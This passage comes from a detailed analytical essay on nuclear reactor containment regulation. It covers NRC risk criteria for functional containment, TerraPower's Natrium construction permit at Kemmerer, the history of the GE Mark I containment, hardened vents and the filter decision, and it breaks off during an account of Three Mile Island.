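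SECY-18-0096 has no number comparable to one in ten. Committee member Dennis Bley told Reckley at the April meeting that he saw no real criteria in the draft. Reckley confirmed that there would be none "in terms of a leak rate or some other physical parameter". The staff were trying to cover reactors ranging from less than a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, with several different coolants, and had settled on a procedure for each designer to derive the criteria. The committee supported this in May, but cautioned that deriving criteria for individual components would not be easy.

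### Comparing frequency with dose

Designers now use the procedure in NEI 18-04, a 2019 guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed it in 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The designer uses a PRA to identify event sequences, estimates the frequency of each, and calculates the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. The designer then plots each sequence's frequency and dose as a point on a chart and compares it with a target curve.

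| Type of event | Frequency per plant per year | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 1 in 100 | Up to 1 rem |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem |
| Rarer events | Below 5 in 10 million | None |

The frequency is for the whole sequence, including any failure of equipment that should have stopped it. In traditional licensing, engineers classified accidents mainly by how often the first fault would occur. Counting the whole sequence may move an accident from the second row to the third or fourth if it starts with a pipe break that happens once in 1,000 years and leads to a large release only if two cooling systems also fail.

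Two other tests supplement the curve. For every design-basis event, the designer repeats the calculation assuming that only safety-related equipment works, which is equipment that must meet the NRC's strictest quality rules. The dose must not exceed 25 rem over the worst two hours. The designer also adds up the risk from all events and compares the total with cumulative targets, including the 1986 health objectives, because a plant could have a hundred sequences that each fall just below the curve but together pose too much risk.

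A review of defense in depth follows these calculations. According to the NRC's enclosure, it should confirm that the plant meets its criteria "without exclusive reliance on single elements of a design or program". Because this rules out only "exclusive" reliance, a designer can still rely on one barrier for nearly all of the protection as long as others contribute something.

### Calculating a release barrier by barrier

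The dose depends on the source term. For water-cooled reactors, regulators have traditionally prescribed a standard release from a melted core. For a mechanistic source term, the designer instead uses the physics and chemistry of each barrier to calculate how much material gets from the fuel to the outside. In 1993 the commissioners accepted such calculations on three conditions. Tests must have shown how the reactor and fuel behave, designers must be able to model the material's movement through every barrier and pathway, and the accidents analyzed must be severe enough to cover the uncertainties in the design.

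In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication. If $I$ is the reactor's inventory of a radioactive substance and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the fractions that get past three successive barriers, the release is

$$S=I\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

In a hypothetical gas-cooled plant, 0.001 of the inventory escapes from the fuel, 0.1 of that escapes from the cooling system, and 0.3 of that leaks from the building. The release is 0.00003 of the inventory. The building on its own would be a very poor containment by the standards of water-cooled plants, whose leakage is usually a fraction of a percent per day, but the fuel has already retained 99.9 percent of the material. The fractions also differ between substances. A noble gas such as krypton would pass through the cooling system and building almost freely, while caesium tends to stick to surfaces.

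The multiplication is reliable only if each fraction reflects what has happened to the other barriers in the same accident. Suppose an earthquake cracks the building and breaks a large coolant pipe, and air enters through the pipe and attacks the fuel coatings. The fractions might become 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and the release would be 0.025 of the inventory, more than 800 times larger.

If one accident in a hundred at this plant is of the earthquake kind, the average release is

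$$0.99\times0.00003+0.01\times0.025\approx0.00028$$

which is about nine times the release in the ordinary accident. An analyst who averaged each barrier over all the accidents first, and only then multiplied, would get about 0.00005, roughly a sixth of the right answer. That mistake hides the fact that the three barriers do badly on the same occasion. Even if only one accident in about 830 were an earthquake, those rare cases would contribute as much to the average release as all the others combined.

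NEI 18-04 deals with this by treating the earthquake as a separate sequence. Suppose accidents happen once in 10,000 years and releasing the whole inventory would give someone at the boundary 10,000 rem. The ordinary accident then gives a dose of 0.3 rem, far below its target of about 25 rem. The earthquake has a frequency of 1 in a million per year and gives 250 rem, enough to cause serious radiation sickness if received quickly. The target at that frequency is about 480 rem, based on a straight line between the last two values on the curve with both scales logarithmic. The plant therefore passes, even though one event defeats most of its protection.

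Under the total-risk view, this result is intended, because the event is very rare. It also means that the method protects against shared causes only if the analysts have thought of them and not underestimated how often they occur. The ACRS raised the same concern about CDF in 1980. With a functional containment, the concern also applies to mitigation, because analysts use the same kind of analysis to estimate how often the barriers are needed and what they retain.

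### The first commercial use, at Kemmerer

TerraPower is the first company to apply functional containment to a commercial power reactor in the United States. Its Natrium plant near Kemmerer, Wyoming, would produce 840 megawatts of heat from metal fuel in a pool of sodium. The NRC's commissioners authorized a construction permit on 4 March 2026 (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026). Kairos Power had proposed a functional containment before TerraPower did, according to the NRC's safety evaluation of Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Tennessee that combines coated fuel particles with a molten-salt coolant.

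The plant has a different set of barriers for each source of radioactive material. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) lists three for the reactor core: the fuel cladding, the boundary of the primary sodium system, and the head access area, a part of the building structure directly above the reactor. For fuel-handling accidents, TerraPower counts transfer casks, storage tanks, ventilation systems and parts of the building, depending on the event. In the preliminary PRA, fuel handling posed the greatest risk of a release. This supports the designers' complaint about the older measures, because CDF would miss accidents involving fuel that has already left the core.

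The barriers do not all have to meet the same standard. The ACRS described inner, safety-related barriers meant to keep doses within the legal limits, and outer barriers that serve as backups and need not be safety-related. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), the committee found that the arrangement had much in common with the containments of earlier sodium reactors, including physical barriers with leak limits and regular tests. It differed mainly in allowing more leakage and in giving some outer components a lower safety classification.

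TerraPower's justification is that the rest of the plant is safer than its predecessors. The sodium pool heats up slowly, two separate systems can remove decay heat without electric power, and two different mechanisms can insert the control rods. The staff put particular weight on the system's low pressure. They found no credible event that would pressurize it, so little would drive radioactive material outward. The ACRS expected the improvements to reduce risk overall, despite the weaker containment.

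TerraPower departs most from earlier practice by excluding the "hypothetical core disruptive accident", which designers of earlier sodium reactors considered. In this accident, the shutdown systems fail, fuel melts and moves into a more reactive arrangement, and the power surges. The surge could force sodium out of the vessel and challenge the containment. TerraPower intends to show in its operating license application that this accident is not credible, and will not design for its consequences.

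Preliminary calculations for TerraPower's reactor cover several accidents in which it fails to shut down. If one control rod withdrew by mistake, or the sodium pumps lost power and coasted to a stop, some fuel rods would fail, but the core's natural response to heat should keep the fuel from melting and the sodium from boiling. If several rods withdrew, or both pumps seized at once, the fuel could melt. TerraPower plans to make those cases less likely with an interlock on the rods and pumps that let sodium flow past a jammed rotor. At the time of the committee's review, the interlock was not classified as safety equipment, but TerraPower had agreed to reconsider the classification.

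According to the staff, accidents that cause substantial melting are so infrequent that they fall outside the plant's licensing basis, the events it must be licensed against. An analyst could still calculate a CCFP for Kemmerer, but the main safety case leaves out nearly every accident the calculation would include. The staff anticipated part of this difficulty in SECY-93-087.

TerraPower has said that it will examine such rare sequences if their frequency is at least 1 in 10 million per year, at a 95 percent confidence level, or if the dose at the site boundary would exceed 1,000 rem over 30 days, whatever the frequency. The second condition resembles a mitigation test because it does not depend on probability, but 1,000 rem is well above a dose that would usually be fatal if received quickly. TerraPower told the committee that it had not yet found a sequence that would exceed this dose.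 The committee noted that the application was unclear about what result would be acceptable for these events.

### What the permit left open

The staff concluded that the preliminary information on functional containment was sufficient for a construction permit, and the ACRS agreed. The commissioners wrote that their decision was not an approval of the design. TerraPower had not asked for approval of any specific safety feature, so the staff made no finding on one. The company needs a separate operating license before it can run the plant.

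Much more evidence is needed before then. The preliminary PRA covers faults inside the plant but leaves out earthquakes, internal fires, internal floods and high winds. These are the events most likely to damage several barriers at once, as the earthquake did in the example. The staff partly compensated by estimating doses with multiple seismic failures and no mitigation, and the company revised how it classifies equipment for earthquakes. The calculation also relies on passive parts such as vessels and pipes, and the staff acknowledged that engineers have limited experience estimating how often these fail.

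The ACRS wanted the final application to include the uncertainties and margins in the core's response to heat, the strength of the fuel, the passive cooling and the way sodium fires develop. The heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt that stores the plant's energy was among the plant's least mature components, and the permit requires annual reports on research into it.

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the NRC should have settled more of this first. In the group's *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), he argued that the staff could finish so quickly only by ignoring serious safety issues or deferring them to the operating license. He objected that the sodium can catch fire, that the reactor's power could rise rapidly, and that the reactor has no "real"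 containment to limit a release if the core melts.

The NRC's staff finished the review about nine months ahead of the original schedule. They attributed the speed to a dedicated team, frequent audits and shorter documents, and maintained that they had not cut corners on safety. Lyman blamed political pressure and said the timing fit the 18-month limit in the president's executive order of May 2025. The staff wrote that the review fell outside the scope of that order but showed that the agency was responsive to it, which does little to rebut him.

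TerraPower cites its fuel in response to the concern about a power surge. Metal fuel stores less heat than the oxide fuel in many earlier sodium reactors, and research at the national laboratories suggests that it is unlikely to move into a more reactive arrangement when it melts. The fuel also contains no added plutonium, which limits the rise in reactivity if sodium boils away. These are good reasons to think the accident is less likely than in older designs. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked TerraPower to quantify the margin before the core's overall response becomes positive, at which point a rise in temperature would increase the power further. Lyman's concern therefore remains a question for the next application.

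The staff's safety evaluation, as Lyman quoted it, "did not come to a final determination" on whether the functional containment was adequate. His strongest objection is that if the NRC later decides it is not, adding a conventional containment after construction has begun would be impractical. The commissioners answer that nobody may operate the plant until they find its final design safe. They also found reasonable assurance that the open questions would be resolved by the time construction finished, which the company expects in February 2031.

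That answer preserves the NRC's legal power to refuse, but refusing will be much more expensive in 2031 than it was in 2026. Lyman puts the cost of the plant at $10 billion, with the Department of Energy contributing up to $2 billion. In 2018, Reckley described a similar complaint from developers, who said that regulatory questions were settled "at the eleventh hour", after they had spent most of the money. If the NRC later rejected the containment, the developer would have the problem it had wanted to avoid. Lyman's phrase "real containment" overstates the physical difference, given the barriers and leak tests that the ACRS described. But it is accurate in the narrower sense that no single pressure-retaining building surrounds the reactor and its cooling system.

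### What takes the place of a mitigation target

The NRC completed Part 53, its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026. Kemmerer's permit was issued under the older Part 50. Besides the comprehensive risk measure, the 2024 proposal for Part 53 had a separate section, 53.250, on defense in depth. A plant that met its dose and risk criteria would still have had to show that it did not depend entirely on one engineered feature, human action or program. The proposal set no minimum share for mitigation. The NRC (2026) counted 915 public comments in 152 submissions. Among other topics, it had specifically asked for comment on how to treat inherent safety characteristics, such as sodium's high boiling point, in judging defense in depth. A designer could argue that such a characteristic needs less backup because a law of physics cannot fail in the way a valve can.

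Older licensing practice included a test closer to a separate mitigation target. Under Part 50, an applicant calculates doses at the site boundary from a hypothetical major accident, which regulators have generally taken to mean a substantial core melt with a large release into the containment. The applicant must do this calculation even if it can show that a melt is very unlikely. For designs that use NEI 18-04, however, the staff now accept doses from the design-basis accidents that the method selects. At Kemmerer, prevention has kept a substantial melt out of this set of accidents, so the dose calculation does not test how well the containment would limit the release from one.

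A regulator who wanted a comparable test for functional containment could remove one barrier at a time and recalculate the dose. For the hypothetical gas-cooled plant, with the same 10,000 rem for a complete release, the results are:

| Barrier assumed to retain nothing | Fraction of inventory released | Dose at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003 | 0.3 rem |
| Building | 0.0001 | 1 rem |
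| Cooling system | 0.0003 | 3 rem |
| Fuel | 0.03 | 300 rem |

The plant can lose its building or its cooling system and stay well below 25 rem, but without the fuel barrier the dose is twelve times that figure. Although the plant nominally has three barriers, it depends mostly on the fuel. The target curve would not reveal this dependence if total failure of the fuel barrier were rarer than 5 in 10 million per year, and reviewers of defense in depth might not object, since the other two barriers do retain some radioactive material.

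A designer of gas-cooled reactors would reply that the last row is unrealistic, because the core contains an enormous number of separately coated particles and no known accident would open all of them. The objection is reasonable, and a regulator could instead assume that the fuel releases, say, 1 percent of its inventory, ten times the calculated amount. The dose would then be 3 rem and the plant would pass, but at 10 percent the dose would be 30 rem and the plant would fail. The regulator would have to choose between those figures with little accident experience, much as the ACRS did when it recommended one chance in ten in 1987.

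## Can strong prevention excuse a weak containment? The Mark I boiling water reactors

Plant Y, the hypothetical reactor with rare core damage and an unreliable containment, resembles the boiling water reactors with General Electric's Mark I containment, which American utilities have run for decades. The United States had 24 of them in 1992. Studies of one, Peach Bottom, estimated a low core damage frequency but a better-than-even chance that the containment would fail early if the core melted. The NRC had to decide whether the low frequency of core damage made up for the high chance of early containment failure.

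### A small containment with a pool of water

The Mark I has two connected steel shells. The drywell, shaped like an upside-down light bulb and backed by reinforced concrete, surrounds the reactor vessel. Large pipes lead from it to the torus, a hollow steel ring half full of water. If a cooling pipe breaks, the steam flows into the water and condenses. General Electric could therefore make the containment small. Peach Bottom's containment has a volume of about 9,000 cubic meters. By the NRC's comparisons, a Mark I has between an eighth and a sixth the volume of a large dry containment at a pressurized water reactor.

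The shell itself is strong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that Peach Bottom's containment would fail at about 148 pounds per square inch, more than twice its design pressure of 56 and close to the failure pressure of large dry containments. This supports General Electric's objection, in *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011), to the suggestion that a simpler containment is weaker.

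The Mark I containment's weaknesses come from its small size. The pool condenses steam but not hydrogen or the gases from eroding concrete, so these gases build up pressure quickly in the small space. The nitrogen in the containment stops the hydrogen from burning but doesn't reduce its pressure. The steel wall is also close enough to the reactor that molten core can reach it and melt through.

According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission official Stephen Hanauer recommended in 1972 that the agency stop accepting containments that rely on a pool or ice to suppress pressure. His superior, Joseph Hendrie, largely agreed but rejected the idea because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power".

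### How strong was prevention at Peach Bottom?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated Peach Bottom's core damage frequency at about 10 in a million per year. The five-plant study of 1990 (NUREG-1150) estimated it at 4.3 in a million per year for accidents that start with a fault inside the plant. Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program* that a long loss of the systems that remove heat from the containment had dominated the earlier estimate. The later analysts judged this accident much less likely because they assumed that operators would vent the containment in time, so Peach Bottom's good prevention depended partly on operators deliberately opening the containment.

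Other reasons for the low figure were particular to Peach Bottom. Its emergency diesel generators had failed to start about a tenth as often as the industry average, its batteries could last at least 12 hours, and operators had seven systems for getting water into the reactor. All 24 reactors had the same containment design, but they did not all have Peach Bottom's protections against accidents, and estimates for Mark I plants in general ranged from about 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year.

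The five-plant study estimated that, after core damage caused by faults inside the plant, the drywell had a 52 percent chance of failing early and the torus a 3 percent chance. "Early" meant no later than about two hours after the core broke through the vessel. The main cause of early failure was molten core melting through the drywell shell. The chance of late failure was 4 percent, and in 27 percent of cases the containment neither failed nor needed venting. In most of the remaining cases, operators vented the containment or stopped the melt inside the vessel.

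The estimates behind these averages differed widely. In a 1988 letter to Senator Lloyd Bentsen, the NRC reported that the study's draft had put the containment's failure probability between 10 and 90 percent. With the draft's core damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 per year, that meant 1 to 9 failures in a million years. The low end would have met the ACRS's one-in-ten objective. The final ranges were still broad because analysts had little data on molten cores and relied heavily on expert judgment.

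Fires and earthquakes weaken the case for Peach Bottom much more. The five-plant study estimated that together they would damage the core 97 times in a million years, more than 20 times as often as faults inside the plant. The chance of early containment failure in an earthquake could be as high as 90 percent. Adding all the causes gives a core damage frequency of about 1 in 10,000 per year, no better than the commissioners' general objective.

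That total uses Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimate of the earthquake hazard, which was significantly higher than EPRI's. Livermore's analysts allowed for much more uncertainty in how ground shaking weakens with distance, while EPRI's divided the region into finer geological zones. So Peach Bottom has very strong prevention against faults inside the plant, but perhaps only ordinary prevention overall.

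However, a failed Mark I containment can still retain much of the radioactive material. Most of what escapes from the fuel before the vessel breaks bubbles through the pool. The analysts' median estimate was that the pool would let through one part in 80, but their range ran from almost everything to one part in 4,000. The concrete reactor building outside the containment would typically hold back two thirds of what reached it. Material released after the vessel breaks can bypass the pool if the drywell has failed. Even so, for accidents inside the plant, the study put the risk of fatal cancer to people nearby orders of magnitude below the NRC's safety goal, and the risk from fires well below it. For earthquakes, the main analysis stopped at the containment and did not estimate deaths.

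### What Harold Denton said about 90 percent

Many critics of the Mark I cite Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, as saying that its containment had a 90 percent chance of failing. An NRC decision on a later petition quotes him from the trade newsletter *Inside NRC* of 9 June 1986. Denton said he lacked "the same warm feeling" about General Electric's containment that he had about larger dry ones. He added that anyone who looked at the Reactor Safety Study would find "something like a 90% probability of that containment failing".

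Denton was therefore citing an eleven-year-old study of one Mark I plant, and the figure applied only after the core had melted. Combined with that study's core damage frequency, it implies about 9 containment failures in a million years. The petitioner applied the figure to 24 reactors as a 90 percent chance of failure "in a nuclear accident", leaving out the condition that the core had melted. Denton was right that the Mark I is small, but he also said its design pressure was lower, and Peach Bottom's is slightly higher than that of a typical large dry containment.

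A second version of the claim appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* article of 22 July 1986, now in the NRC's files. Wayne Houston, a deputy director at the agency, said that a new study would show the containment failing in nine out of ten types of severe accident. The CCFP would be 90 percent if all ten types were equally frequent, but it could be far lower if the one type in which the containment held accounted for most core damage.

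Houston also made the simplest version of the argument that prevention excuses a weak containment. He conceded the finding might be "a little scary for the public", but said an accident severe enough to test the containment was unlikely. The NRC was not ordering any changes, and he thought really major ones would be economically unfeasible. Cordell Reed of Commonwealth Edison, a utility with four General Electric reactors, disputed the number. He said the true failure rate was "way, way less" than 90 percent because the analysts had not given operators enough credit for venting.

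In its letter to Bentsen two years later, the NRC said that the calculated failure probability "does not in itself constitute an unacceptable risk", since core damage was so unlikely. It then gave defense in depth as the reason to look for improvements anyway.

### The improvements the staff examined

That search became the Containment Performance Improvement program, which the NRC's staff planned in 1987. Hulman recorded in *Summary of March 27, 1987 Meeting with BWR Owners Group/IDCOR* that the owners of Mark I plants thought no modification studied so far was worth its cost. Their consultant Robert Henry had calculated that the steel shell would survive contact with the molten core, because heat would flow quickly into the concrete below and the water above. The NRC's staff and contractors had reached significantly different results.

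A workshop in Baltimore in February 1988 did not settle the dispute over the steel shell, but most participants came to agree that water on the drywell floor would trap radioactive material even if it did not protect the shell. The staff could therefore recommend water without first resolving the dispute.

They examined six kinds of improvement:

| Measure | Purpose | Staff's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
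| Nitrogen during startup and shutdown, and a spare supply | Stop hydrogen from burning | Little benefit |
| Backup water supply that needs no normal or emergency AC power | Cool the core, or the debris if the core melts | Recommended |
| Hardened vent | Remove heat and relieve pressure | Recommended |
| More reliable valves for lowering reactor pressure | Let low-pressure pumps inject water, and stop molten fuel from spraying out | Recommended |
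| Curbs or walls on the floor | Keep molten core away from the shell | Unproven and potentially expensive |
| Better emergency procedures and training | Help operators use the equipment | Recommended |

The staff also wanted to speed up implementation of a 1988 rule on station blackout, the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency AC power.

*Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 155* (Jordan, 1989) includes the staff's estimates as an attachment. Edward Jordan chaired the CRGR, the committee of senior NRC officials that reviewed new requirements before they went to the commissioners. The staff expected the package to reduce core damage frequency by a factor of five to ten and total risk by a factor of more than ten. They also expected it to prevent between 145 and 1,330 person-rem per reactor per year (a person-rem is one rem of radiation dose to one person). At $1,000 per person-rem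 over the remaining 25 years of operation, the package was worth between $3.6 million and $33 million per reactor.

The staff estimated the cost at $1.6 million to $3.1 million per plant, but one owner had already spent about $7.3 million on similar changes. At that price, the package was still well worth the money for the riskiest plants, but for the safest it would have cost twice what it was worth.

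### Why the vent passed the cost test and the other measures did not

The NRC's later summary of the program compared the measures by how much radiation dose each would prevent for every million dollars spent. At $1,000 per person-rem, a measure had to prevent at least 1,000 person-rem per million dollars to pay for itself. These are the results in the NRC's summary:

| Measures | Person-rem prevented per $1 million |
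|---|---|
| Faster blackout rule alone | 990 |
| Blackout rule and vent | 4,060 to 9,630 |
| Blackout rule and pressure-lowering valves | 72 to 290 |
| Blackout rule and backup water | 62 to 190 |
| All four | 1,810 to 14,400 |

The case for the package depended on the vent. But evaluating the valves and the water supply separately understated the value of each, because a low-pressure pump cannot inject water into the reactor until the valves lower its pressure.

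The staff tested the two together as an addition to the vent. If blackout accidents happened 6 times in a million years and the shell melted through in half of the core melts, the pair prevented 190 to 630 person-rem per million dollars and failed the test. If they happened 10 times in a million years, the average for Mark I plants, and the shell always melted through, the pair prevented 530 to 1,780 person-rem per million dollars. At 35 times in a million years, again with certain melt-through, the range was about 1,600 to 5,300, and the pair clearly passed. Whether the pair passed therefore depended on how often blackout accidents happened and how likely the shell was to melt through, and experts still disagreed about the shell.

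Jordan's committee thought this item-by-item accounting weakened the staff's case. It wanted the paper to stress defense in depth, with a "reasonable expectation" that the containment would limit the consequences of a core melt, comparable to the expectation at most pressurized water reactors, which amounts to a mitigation target without a number. The committee still considered cost relevant, and called the gap between the estimated and actual costs a major weakness.

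Only the Mark I received a generic recommendation. The Mark II, a later General Electric design, has a larger volume, so pressure builds more slowly and operators have more time to restore cooling. The nine Mark II reactors had six different floor layouts, and in some, molten core could destroy the pipes that carry gas into the pool. A vent might then release gas that had never passed through the water. In the still larger Mark III and the ice-condenser containments, the hydrogen igniters would not work in a blackout. Large dry containments were already unlikely to fail early. In NRC's *Completion of Containment Performance Improvement Program and Forwarding of Insights* (1990), the staff asked the owners of all these plants to consider improvements as part of their own risk studies but did not require any.

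### How opening the containment can save the core

In most accidents the core melts first and the containment may fail afterward, but in the accident that dominated the 1975 results for Peach Bottom, the containment fails first. Pumps keep the core covered, but nothing removes the heat that collects in the pool, so the pressure rises until the containment fails after 20 to 30 hours.

The core then loses its water in one of several ways and melts with the containment already open. High pressure in the containment can force the reactor's relief valves shut, so the reactor's pressure rises too high for the low-pressure pumps to add water. When the containment breaks, the sudden drop in pressure can also make the hot pool water boil inside the pumps and stop them.

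A vent interrupts this sequence by letting steam out before the containment breaks. The gas leaves from the space above the water in the torus, so it has already passed through the pool. If the core is undamaged, the vent releases only the small amount of radioactive material normally present in the reactor's water.

Mark I plants already had vent lines, but these usually ran through sheet-metal ducts that could withstand only a few pounds per square inch. At accident pressures the ducts would burst and fill the reactor building with steam, which could injure workers and damage the equipment they needed. "Hardening" a vent means replacing the ducts with pipe that can withstand the pressure.

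Boston Edison installed a vent pipe at its Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts before the NRC asked other plants to do so. According to the company's description, which the NRC circulated (NRC, 1989), the 8-inch pipe bypasses the ducts and leads to the main stack. It can carry away about 1 percent of the reactor's full power as steam. Two valves and a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure, block the pipe in normal operation. To open the outer valve, operators need a key, and someone must first replace a fuse. The inner valve closes automatically when containment pressure rises, so a worker has to install an electrical jumper to open it. The disk is set to burst below the containment's design pressure.

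The vent lowers both core damage frequency and the CCFP, the two measures that conflict at Mark I plants. Suppose that in a million years a plant would have 10 core damage events from lost heat removal, all with a failed containment, and 10 from other causes, half of them with early containment failure. Its CCFP is 15 in 20, or 0.75. If a vent prevents nine of the 10 events from lost heat removal, total core damage events fall from 20 to 11, releases fall from 15 to 6, and the CCFP falls to 0.55. The CCFP falls because the vent prevents accidents in which the containment always fails. The containment performs no better in the remaining accidents, and the CCFP is still more than five times the objective of 0.1.

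### The price of a deliberate release

After a core melt, the vent becomes a release path for radioactive material. The NRC's staff estimated that the pool would reduce most of this material by a factor of 10 to 100, but it does not trap the noble gases. Keeping those gases in the reactor for 12 hours instead of one could reduce the dose a mile away by a factor of about 30, according to notes the staff prepared for the 1987 meeting.

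Operators must weigh a certain release against a possible larger one. If $S_v$ is the harm from venting, $S_f$ the harm from an uncontrolled failure, and $p$ the chance of that failure without venting, then opening the vent reduces the expected harm only when

$$p>\frac{S_v}{S_f}$$

If venting does a tenth of the harm that containment failure would, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds one in ten. This rule overstates the case for venting at Peach Bottom, because much of the danger there came from the shell melting through, which venting does not prevent. If the shell fails, gas escapes through the hole instead of the vent, and much of the vent's benefit is lost. Even when the containment was vented and never failed, the analysts thought that as much as 40 percent of the core's iodine might escape, at the extreme end of their range.

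NIRS objected that the vent replaced a passive barrier with a decision by operators, who could now expose the public to radiation to save the containment. This is a real drawback, since operators can open a vent by mistake or too early, and at some plants they may not be able to close it again from the control room. But without a vent, the containment at these plants would break if heat removal failed for long enough. Before core damage, a controlled release of slightly radioactive steam is clearly better than a broken containment.

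### A request backed by the threat of an order

The staff wanted the NRC to order the whole package. Jordan's committee preferred a fast-track regulation, partly because plant owners could contest individual orders at hearings and delay the work. In July 1989 the commissioners chose neither, because they wanted to allow for differences between plants. They told the owners to consider the valves and the water supply in their own risk studies.

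They made an exception for the vent. NRC's *Installation of a Hardened Wetwell Vent (Generic Letter 89-16)* (1989) "strongly encourages" owners to install one voluntarily, which they could do without prior approval. The letter estimated that a reliable vent would make core damage from loss of heat removal about ten times less likely, and gave a default cost of $750,000. If an owner declined, the staff would analyze the costs and benefits for that plant and order the installation if the results supported it.

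The threat worked. According to *Final Status Report on the Mark I Containment Performance Improvement Program* (Taylor, 1995), the staff's analyses supported requiring vents at the plants whose owners had first refused. Those owners then agreed to install them, so the staff never issued an order. By January 1995 every operating Mark I plant had a hardened vent except Browns Ferry 1 and 3, which were in long shutdowns and would get theirs before restarting.

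The owners accepted a less demanding vent than the staff had first proposed. The draft order of January 1989 called for a vent that would work during a severe accident and for up to 24 hours into a station blackout. In 1990 the staff approved criteria, drafted by the owners' group, that covered only the loss of heat removal. The staff considered it "desirable (but not a requirement)" that operators be able to open the valves from the control room during a blackout. Each plant's risk study would address the need for venting during a blackout.

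So the commissioners quickly and cheaply obtained the part of the package that was best at preventing core damage, but not a vent designed for use after prevention had failed. According to Physics Today's *US warned on vents before failure at Fukushima plant* (2011), Anthony Sarrack, an engineer at a Minnesota reactor, later warned the NRC that his plant's vents depended on electric power and on workers who might be incapacitated. He wanted a more passive system, but managers in the plant's operations department preferred to keep direct control.

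### The vent orders and the decision on filters

In March 2011, crews at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant struggled to vent Mark I containments without power. A year later the NRC issued order EA-12-050, which required reliable hardened vents at Mark I and Mark II plants. Operators had to be able to use them in a prolonged blackout, which the 1990 criteria had left out. But the order did not require the vents to work after the core had melted.

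The staff took up that question in SECY-12-0157, a November 2012 paper that gave the commissioners four choices: keep the existing order, require vents that could withstand a severe accident, require such vents with filters, or let each owner meet a performance standard for limiting releases. The staff recommended filters. A filter passes the vented gas through water or another material that captures most of the radioactive particles and iodine. Several European countries had installed filters after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Mary Lampert, who directed a local group near the Pilgrim plant, also supported filters in *Pilgrim Watch Comment Regarding Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems for BWRs* (2012).

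The staff estimated that a filter would cost about $15 million per reactor, and acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify were worth less than this. They based their recommendation on defense in depth, the uncertainty of the risk estimates and the known weakness of these containments. A filter would also make it easier for operators to decide whether to vent. If it reduces the harm from venting to a hundredth of the harm from an uncontrolled failure, venting is worthwhile even when the chance of failure is only slightly above one in a hundred.

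In March 2013 the commissioners declined to require filters. They chose vents that could withstand a severe accident, and told the staff to study filters and other ways of limiting releases as part of a possible regulation. In June, Order EA-13-109 replaced the 2012 order. Its first phase required a vent from the torus that would work in the heat, radiation and hydrogen of a core melt. In the second phase, owners could add a vent from the drywell or show that they were unlikely to need one. They generally chose to provide a way to pump water into the reactor or drywell after core damage, much like the backup supply that the staff had recommended in 1989. In August 2015 the commissioners ended work on the wider regulation, including the possible filter requirement.

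The engineering argument for putting water first is that a filter cleans only the gas that passes through it, so it does little if the core melts through the shell. Water may protect the shell, and it traps some radioactive material even if the shell fails. This argument supports the second phase of the order, but it doesn't show that a filter would add too little once the water was in place.

The cost argument depends heavily on how rare core damage is. For example, a reactor with 25 years left to run and a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of core damage in that time. A $15 million filter would then pay for itself only if it prevented an average of $30 billion of harm per core damage accident. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the break-even figure falls to $6 billion.

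On this reasoning, strong prevention does excuse a weak containment, because mitigation becomes proportionally less valuable as prevention improves. The reasoning is sound if the estimated core damage frequency is accurate. At Peach Bottom, including fires and earthquakes raised that estimate by a factor of more than 20. A filter's estimated value would have risen by about as much if it worked equally well in those accidents. Strong prevention is therefore least able to excuse a weak containment in the events that are hardest to predict and most likely to damage both the preventive systems and the containment.

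Under defense in depth, however, strong prevention does not excuse a weak containment. A containment with even odds of failing early if the core melts is a poor second layer, however rare the melt. It is harder to know how much improvement is enough. The commissioners had accepted a CCFP of one in ten for new designs but never applied it as a limit to the Mark I plants. Without such a limit, the staff could argue that a filter would strengthen the second layer, but not that the layer was inadequate without one.

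## What three accidents show about containment

Strong prevention is a poor reason to accept a weak containment if the event that melts the core can also defeat the containment. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 show whether this happens in practice. Together they destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in almost all of the iodine and caesium, but the other four reactors had large releases.

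### Three Mile Island: an accident that left the building alone

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized water reactor, and let water drain from the cooling system. The operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water. About half of the core melted, and roughly 20 tonnes of molten material ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel, which held. Neither the stuck valve nor the operators' mistake impaired the containment building, and the plant never lost grid power.

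The most severe load on the building came nearly ten hours into the accident, when hydrogen from the reaction of the cladding with steam caught fire inside it. The pressure peaked at 29 pounds per square inch and the gas reached about 650 degrees Celsius, according to *Lessons learned from hydrogen generation and burning during the TMI-2 event*. The burn posed no serious threat to the building, which had a design pressure of 60 pounds per square inch, and hardly anyone noticed it for the first few days.

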